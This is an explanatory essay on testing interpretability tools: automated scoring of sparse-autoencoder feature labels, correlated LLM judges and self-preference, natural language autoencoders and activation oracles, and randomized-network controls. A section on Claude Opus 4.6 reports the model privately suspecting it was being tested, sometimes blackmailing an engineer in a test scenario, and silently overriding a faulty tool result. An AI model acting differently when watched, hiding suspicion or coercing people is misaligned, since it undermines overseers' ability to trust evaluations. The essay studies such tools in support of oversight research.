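The test can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their labels and scores. Because of how the software chose which tokens to mark, passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. A simple rule that was given the number of marks on the non-activating passages, but not the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with an average of 83.8% for the language models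 that had read the label.

So a high score on these passages need not be evidence about the label. However, the language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the clue, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of a scorer built on Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Do the scores agree with human judgment?

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared language models with people on a task that needs no label. The judge sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and picks the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

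People picked the right passage 64% of the time across 105 features, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with the human scores at 0.83. Claude also tended to find features less interpretable than people did, whereas an overly agreeable judge would find them more interpretable.

These people were the two researchers, so the comparison does not show that outsiders would agree with them. In a smaller set of 40 features, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's, though each feature had only three to five trials.

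Label-based scores matched human performance on the odd-one-out task less consistently, with a correlation of 0.77 for fuzzing but only 0.48 for detection. Part of the mismatch may come from the labels, because a person can see what four passages have in common even when the explainer has described it badly. A low detection score is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

We could not infer the false-alarm rate even from a high correlation. If a scorer rated every feature 20 percentage points higher than a person would, their scores would correlate perfectly, but with a fixed passing score, the scorer could accept many features that the person would reject.

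### Why more copies of a judge do not help

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges, but judges that make the same mistakes add little. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has an error variance of v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is instead

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

This is the variance we would get from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent judges. Even a million of them would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.8, or 1.25.

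*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. For 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labeled, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Any disagreement with the human majority counted as an error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

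The models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Some of these items were ambiguous, so the human majority was not always a clear standard. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people do about twice as well as panels of models.

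Choosing models from different companies may help only a little. In Kohli's data, errors correlated at 0.39 on average between developers and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions for online shops. It found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 between families and 0.53 within them, and its 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Neither study covers feature labels, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

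Independence also adds little when the judges barely discriminate. If ten fully independent judges, each as lenient as the one in the table, all said yes, the probability would rise only from 50% to 63%. A single "yes" from the discriminating judge would raise it far more.

### Judges that prefer their own work

A model that checks its own labels might also favor them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes how six recent models handled tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. The models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same happened with feature labels, a model would accept too many of its own mistakes, and its approval would be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

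Other studies suggest the bias is real but not universal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no clear bias either way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own medical answers higher than other models ranked the same answers. But no doctors rated the answers, so some of these preferences may have been correct. The bias may also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that work with images as well as text, found some favoritism in nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models.

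A judge can also appear to favor its own answers because it is unsure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for the quality of the judge, and average self-preference on a set of math problems fell by almost 99%. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

This bias matters most when a model rates how good a label sounds. It can affect the score less in the four-step procedure, where the scorer has to predict activations, because a bias toward the label doesn't make those predictions correct.

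### When automated scoring is good evidence

The best defense of automated scoring is that it tests predictions on text the explainer has not seen. Blondlot's assistant is known to have faced a comparable test only once, and he failed it. An automated scorer faces a test it could fail every time it is used, and researchers can measure how often it accepts a wrong label.

The defense does not cover every study that uses the method. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used Gemini Flash to write and score the labels, and tested them on the same passages that Gemini Flash had read when writing them. A good score then shows that a label summarizes those passages, but the label could still fail on others.

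Swapping the labels gives a simple negative control when the passages are new. Chen cut passages at random points, so that a token's position would not reveal whether it was active, and asked Jev, a commercial model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, to predict the activations of 49 features. With the right labels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33 for Jev and 0.19 for Llama. With labels from other features, it was 0.01 and 0.02, so both models were clearly using the labels.

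Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if the score beats every simple rule that ignores the label and a swapped label's score does not. This is a reasonable minimum for claiming that a label predicts a dictionary entry, but it is not enough for a claim about the model, because SAEs trained on random networks scored almost as well as ordinary ones in work Chen cites.

Swapped labels are also easy to catch. A scorer that rejects "French cooking" as a label for a legal feature might still accept "citations" when the feature responds only to citations of the Supreme Court. Zhang and Wang tested a subtler error on 80 artificial features, using wrong labels that exchanged what activated a feature strongly with what activated it moderately. Their ordering test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, but tests that checked only whether a feature was active did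 so for at most 22.

A judge's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of wrong label it is given. The rate that matters is for the mistake a researcher is most likely to have made, and measuring it requires wrong labels close to the proposed one. To support the label "citations of the Supreme Court", researchers would need to show that the scorer does worse with "citations" and with "legal language" than with the proposed label, on passages where these alternatives lead to different predictions from it.

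## Models trained to describe activations in words

A verbalizer describes an activation directly, so it needs neither an SAE dictionary nor example texts. It is often a copy of the model under study, and it produces a fluent description of any activation it receives. This makes it the interpretability tool most like the assistant in the N-ray legend, who confirmed every observation.

An activation may contain something that a reader of the text could not know, such as a suspicion that the model never wrote down. But a verbalizer is also a language model, so it can work out roughly what the text was about and write a plausible story about how a model would interpret it. A description invented this way can look the same as one that reports what the activation contains, and most of the tests below are attempts to distinguish the two.

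### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It replies with four or five short passages.
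- The **reconstructor** reads only this description and turns it back into an activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

Training tries to make the reconstructed activation match the original:

loss = average of (distance between activation and reconstruction)²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of (distance between activation and mean activation)²

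The fraction of variance explained is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than returning the mean every time. Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cats, and both are equally common. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor turns "dogs" into (0.75, 0.25) and "cats" into (0.25, 0.75), each squared error is 0.125, and the fraction explained is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75.

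The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn at the same time. The verbalizer generates several descriptions of an activation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to the best reconstructions. The reconstructor learns to reproduce the original activation more closely from the descriptions it receives.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the team began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The team says its prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and further training raised this to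 between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Why false words can give a good reconstruction

Suppose the verbalizer in the example writes "cats" for every dog activation and "dogs" for every cat activation, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "cats" into (0.75, 0.25). The fraction explained is still 0.75, but every description is false. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that every reconstruction score stays the same if the reconstructor undoes a consistent change in the meanings of words. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions are true as a person would read them.

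Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in English.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the subtler problem that a description may be good enough to reconstruct an activation without correctly explaining what the model is doing. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second part, which is what an investigator wants to know about, could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction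 score much.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study by outside researchers, tests how much it matters whether the warm-start summaries are true. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it explained 0.70 of the variance. They then asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false and trained another NLA on the result. The second NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible.

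Training can remove some kinds of false content. When the same researchers added the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because it never varied, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training is less likely to remove false statements that vary with the text, since these can help the reconstructor.

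Even the false summaries usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly, which may partly explain the high score. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, still explained 0.67.

### How many claims are false?

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. In general, the themes were right more often than the details, and false claims were usually related to the text.

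A forum post from July 2026, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, reports a higher error rate. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, and the fraction of variance explained rose from 0.185 to 0.413. A judge model classified about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions as unsupported by the input. The result comes from one author and one model, and the reconstructions were much less accurate than Anthropic's.

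| Verbalizer | Variance explained | Claims rated as true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, by Anthropic | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal warm start | 0.70 | 7.6% of all claims |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false warm start | 0.68 | 0.7% of all claims |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, forum post | 0.41 | About 10% of names, numbers and quotations |

These rates come from different judges and different ways of counting, so only large differences between them are informative. Even so, the Opus verbalizer has the most accurate descriptions, despite a lower reconstruction score than either Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer. Further training did not improve accuracy. The error rate stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-7B with the normal warm start.

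In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the reconstructions depend on specific claims in the descriptions at all. Dingeto took descriptions from Anthropic's released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, and reconstructed the activation again. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes lowered the score noticeably. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

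The forum author found what looks like the opposite. Swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind reduced the fraction explained by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the themes and style reduced it by only 0.072. The two results may be compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time and the forum author changed all the specifics at once. Each false detail may still give the reconstructor a little information about the activation. If the text mentions Mike, for instance, "James" is wrong but still indicates a man's name.

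The forum author then added a reward for mentioning names and numbers that occur in the input. The share of names and numbers in the descriptions that also appeared in the input rose from 12% to 42%, with no loss in reconstruction. However, this reward trains the verbalizer to repeat the text, which someone investigating a model usually has already. The improvement gives no reason to trust claims about what the model was thinking. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the descriptions have to convey about the activations, and report that this slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of open models.

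Dingeto also looked for private codes, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor come to rely on false wording that only they use in that way. On artificial stories with known content, standard training produced such codes in all five runs. Dingeto detected them with a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. With the second reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, but true claims still had an effect. An independent judge was useful here because the original reconstructor shared the code and so could not be used to detect it.

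Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the released tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the Claude descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in the NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Testing claims about what the model is thinking

A transcript can't confirm that a model is planning a rhyme, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this claim with an intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "had to grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the line break suggested that the model would end the next line with "rabbit", but they also contained an invented quotation about someone wearing a white jacket.

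The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation at the line break. When they added enough of this difference, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

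This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a change that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation, because a researcher who had seen the couplet could have written both descriptions by hand. The claim is still plausible, since earlier work found rhyme planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 with a different method.

The push might also have promoted the word "mouse" without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, though neither version of the description contained an instruction to do so.

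Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that affected Opus's choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the push acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. If so, the experiment does not show what the original activation represented. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the experiment, because the team could not reproduce Opus's preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

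#### Does Claude know that it is being tested?

In the Opus 4.6 audit, the team reported that Opus suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so the team changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They took descriptions of Opus's activations at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response as aware if a grading model found a sign of awareness in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

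The measure changed as they expected in three comparisons:

- It was higher in most tests than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% in a test of destructive coding and under 1% in ordinary conversations.
- It rose when the researchers pushed Opus's activations toward a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way.
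- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results make it likely that the verbalizer responds to something that differs between tests and real use, but they do not show that this is a belief about being tested. As Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that only registered an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. Some descriptions that the grading model counted as showing awareness named the benchmark. A verbalizer could name it by recognizing the style of the task, even if Opus had drawn no conclusion from that style.

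One test, in which Opus could blackmail an engineer, also served as an accidental positive control because Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion. The team attributes this to sampling only 50 points from long responses, but also found that descriptions of activations right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The tool can therefore miss suspicion that Opus has openly expressed, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

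### A reader without the activations

A simple negative control is to give another model the input text but no activations and ask it the same questions. Wood did something similar when he swapped the steel file for a piece of wood.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a paper first released in 2025, ran this control on two methods older than NLAs. One, called LIT, trains a model to answer questions about all the activations at one layer. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into an untrained copy of the model. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation that contains a star. These were the average accuracies:

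| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, from the text alone | 64% | 68% |

LIT can match a reader of the text without seeing the text, which is impressive. But a correct answer on these tasks is about equally likely whether or not the verbalizer has found anything beyond the input, so it is almost no evidence that the verbalizer has.

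Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To test whether the answers drew on information in the target model or in the verbalizer, the team invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the invented facts fit the associations of each person's name, but only 3% of the time when the team shuffled the facts between people. The verbalizer's answers were apparently based on the names rather than on what the target model had learned. In a third version, with made-up places and foods, every method scored zero.

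A score of zero could also mean that the activations did not contain the facts at the layers the team used. But this doesn't easily explain the drop from 72% to 3%, because the verbalizer kept giving answers that suited the names. The experiments cover models with 8 billion parameters, and none uses an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of their own benchmarks, on which they expect a language model with the full text would also score well.

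### Text inversion

Activation oracles are a type of verbalizer that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that these could recover facts that had been trained into a model and did not appear in the input. However, about 600,000 of the oracles' roughly one million training examples asked for words near the activation. These examples gave the oracles practice in what Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call "text inversion", which means recovering nearby words from an activation and paraphrasing them.

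The most useful of the new tests kept the words the same and changed the information given to the model. One version of a problem gave Qwen 3 32B the length and width of a swimming pool, and another gave only the area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the model's reasoning in either version, and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account, reports that the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

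In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before Qwen wrote it. It kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369. On politically sensitive topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more censored facts when given no activations than when given some, so those facts came from its own training.

The swimming-pool test would be stronger if another tool had detected a difference in Qwen's activations at those phrases. Without that evidence, there may have been no difference for the oracle to find. The oracle did better in a test where the researchers knew the activations had changed, because they had pushed them slightly toward the concept of a pirate. It detected the change before a reader of Qwen's output could. The oracle therefore extracted information from the activations that was not in the text, though this information is simpler than the reason for an answer.

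Jakkli and colleagues recommend repeating every test without activations as a standard check. Some of the weaknesses may be fixable, but in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that an improved training method brought only marginal gains in ability and larger gains in ease of use.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles, which have no reconstructor. Denamganaï ran a similar test on Anthropic's released NLAs, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts after reading either the NLA description or the conversation.

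Some accounts may seem more believable than others regardless of the evidence, so Denamganaï also measured the judge's score with descriptions from the wrong conversations. The reported gain is the improvement over that baseline as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the baseline were 50% and the judge scored 56% with the right descriptions, the gain would be 6/50, or 12%.

Given the NLA description, the judge had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They conveyed the general subject of the conversation but lost most of the detail that separated a true account from a similar false one. An activation oracle's answers did little better, giving the same judge a gain of 19%.

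A second test asked the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer, which the text could not show. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, so the activation contained the information. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

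This is the most damaging result for the open-model NLAs, because the experiment tested the kind of claim investigators need most and included the positive control missing from the swimming-pool test. It covered only one kind of hidden cause in two fairly small models, and newer NLAs may do better. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model, and reported improvements from using activations at several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

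Dingeto proposes training the model under study to keep chosen information easy to read, instead of changing the verbalizer. In Pythia 160M, a very small model, this training let a new verbalizer correctly report 44% of the chosen words, up from 6%. A simple classifier still identified them more reliably. The method works only for information chosen in advance, and only a developer could apply it to a commercial model.

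### Which claims pass and what outsiders can check

The strongest results for verbalizers are those where other evidence confirmed the description. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in Russian. Plausible descriptions based only on the English text would have been unlikely to lead the team to those examples.

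In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool replied.

Released verbalizers have also passed a test that they could not have passed by text inversion alone. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that verbalizers could name words that several models had learned to hide, even when all the models had read the same text. So verbalizers can report information that is not in the input. They have not been shown to do so reliably, and a reader cannot tell from a single description whether it contains such information.

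A description's themes are therefore a reasonable source of ideas, especially if they recur at neighboring tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be a sign of accuracy. Names and quotations need checking against the text. Claims about why a model acted as it did need support from another method before being relied on, and Anthropic gives much the same advice.

Almost all the outside tests of NLAs relied on Anthropic's released code or its NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can download a verbalizer such as *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* with its matching reconstructor, or try the descriptions on Neuronpedia. Outsiders can use these releases to change the warm start, alter single claims or use a different reconstructor. Repeating the normal training on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of the data, they reached 0.70 of variance explained,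 close to Anthropic's 0.75.

Outside researchers cannot do any of this with the Claude verbalizers. Failures found on open models may not carry over to Claude's, because the Opus verbalizer makes fewer false claims than the ones outsiders have trained. But the checks on Opus share many possible sources of error. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were both copies of Opus, another Claude model wrote the warm-start summaries, and a third Claude model judged the claims.

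The control without activations would be easier for outsiders to run, because it needs no access to Claude's weights. If Anthropic published the test transcripts along with the NLA results, outsiders could ask other models to identify the responses in which Opus suspected a test, using the text alone. If those models picked the same responses as those the NLA flagged, the NLA results would add little evidence of a hidden suspicion.

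## Randomized networks and interventions as controls

When Wood removed the prism in Nancy, the pattern it supposedly created should have disappeared. Interpretability researchers can run a similar negative control by replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so any "learned" features an analysis finds there must come from something else. Researchers can also intervene in the trained model and record what it does next. The results of either test can contradict a finding even if everyone involved hopes to confirm it.

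### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. This was a statistical error, caused by testing thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing, about ten will pass.

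Méloux and colleagues named their paper after the salmon and got a similar result with BERT, an older language model from Google. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 texts from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each text. Several of the main patterns in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the averages also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of reviews that were not in its training data.

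The comparison with the salmon is not exact. The salmon result was pure chance, because nothing about the photographs could reach a dead brain, whereas the random network did receive the reviews. Suppose its weights turn "superb" into (0.3, −1.2) and "dull" into (1.1, 0.4). The numbers are arbitrary, but each word gets roughly the same ones every time, so a probe can learn which averages tend to go with positive reviews. The probe has found real information about sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned anything about it.

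### A formal test

Méloux and colleagues turn this control into a statistical test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomized copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of randomized copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 copies to pass at the usual 5% level.

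The team applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, so a researcher who had made only that comparison would have reported a discovery at every layer. But no layer passed the test against random networks. This does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because one random copy that scores well by luck is enough to make a layer fail. The trained network's advantage over the random ones was also growing in the later layers.

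Other findings passed this control. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat it in BERT's middle layers, but by a smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. In Pythia 160M, probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names beat the random baseline in the final layers. The control can therefore separate stronger findings from weaker ones.

For the test with place names, the team randomized the layers but kept the model's word vectors, the learned lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. What a comparison can show depends on such choices:

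| What researchers randomize | What stays the same | What a clear drop in the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Text and architecture | Training made a difference |
| All the weights except the word vectors | Text, architecture and learned word vectors | Training the layers made a difference |
| The answers, such as "positive review" | Text and trained model | The probe was not just fitting noise |
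| The word vectors, with new noise each time a word appears | Trained layers | The result depends on which words the model reads |

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran most of these comparisons on SAEs. They trained SAEs on the activations of trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of several randomized versions of each. As a further control, they fed the trained model noise in place of its word vectors.

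Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then, as the judge, scored them by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Trained and randomized models had similar scores, both far above those of the model that received noise. In the largest model, the trained network's scores fell in the later layers.

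A high average label score is therefore about as likely whether or not the model has learned anything, so it provides almost no evidence that training produced the features.

#### Does a random network just pass on its input?

A defender of SAEs can object that this control removes less than it seems to. Language already has structure, and a random network may preserve it. The algebra supports this for a layer that only multiplies its input by a table of random numbers, W. If the input is 2 × French + 1 × dog, the output is

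W × (2 × French + 1 × dog) = 2 × (W × French) + 1 × (W × dog)

The directions have changed, but the strengths are still 2 and 1. An SAE has to learn the directions anyway, so the scrambled ones are not necessarily harder to find. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and real word vectors through small random networks with such steps, and the results suggest that these networks can preserve sparse structure or even add to it.

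The features fit this explanation. One feature from a fully randomized Pythia 6.9B responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These uses share little except the token, which an untrained network would still pass on. The noise control removed any consistent link between a word and its vector, and label scores collapsed even though the layers were fully trained.

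To measure how far features depend on single tokens, the team calculated the entropy of each feature's activation. If a share p of the activation falls on each token, then

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all tokens)

A feature's entropy is 0 if it responds only to "Stark" and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as we would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts, but stayed low in randomized models. Unlike its randomized versions, the trained Pythia 6.9B also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

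The objection therefore defends trained features, but it also confirms the criticism of label scores. Matching scores for trained and randomized networks show that the score mostly tracks the text and is no higher for more abstract features. They do not show that trained models' features are empty, and Heap and colleagues explicitly disclaim that conclusion. They tested only Pythia models, so the gap might be larger in stronger models with more abstract features.

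### Why beating a random network proves little

Méloux and colleagues call removing dead-salmon errors "a very low bar". A finding that passes has only done better than the explanation that a trained model computes at random, which hardly anyone believes. A more serious alternative would be that the model does the same task in a different way than the finding claims.

Méloux and colleagues attribute many of the field's false discoveries to non-identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the available observations. For example, if all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we can't work out what they are by measuring the sum more precisely.

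The same can happen with a network. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the real one, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. Its error is

error = average over the questions of (distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer)

The researcher chooses the questions, the kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure distance. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error.

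Suppose a network computes the same answer along two pathways, A and B, and either is enough. One team keeps only A, finds that the output is still right and concludes that A alone produces the answer. Another team keeps only B and concludes that B alone does. Both explanations have zero error on the test each team ran, and both would easily beat a random network, so repeating those tests on more examples cannot decide between them. The teams could instead remove A. The output would not change, which contradicts the claim that A alone produces the answer.

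The more features, layers and circuits researchers consider, the more likely it is that some explanation will fit the data by accident. This is also one reason SAE features can change with the random seed.

### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a label

To label a feature, someone has to judge whether a set of texts resembles a description. An intervention can test a prediction more directly. If replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the model's answer from 8 to 6, researchers can check whether the model writes 6. They can also rerun the model with the same prompt and weights, changing only the chosen activation.

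N-ray research had no real equivalent to these interventions. Blondlot's photographs came closest, but they showed only that one spot was somewhat darker than another, which could have had other causes. A predicted change in a model's output from one specific answer to another is much harder to explain away.

This advantage shrinks when the output is a long text and a language model has to decide whether it changed as predicted, because that brings back the problems of relying on a judge. Even a clear result supports less than researchers often claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing a component has a well-defined effect on the output, but that the component may still not be where the model performs the computation.

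### How interventions can mislead

#### Random directions can have effects too

A successful edit along a learned direction is weak evidence about that direction if many others would change the output in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomizing parts of the SAE while leaving the model unchanged. They trained SAEs with 73,728 dictionary entries on Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values, and training could adjust only when and how strongly each entry became active. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

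The researchers then tried to edit single facts. For a prompt about Paris, they replaced some feature strengths with those for Tokyo. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.
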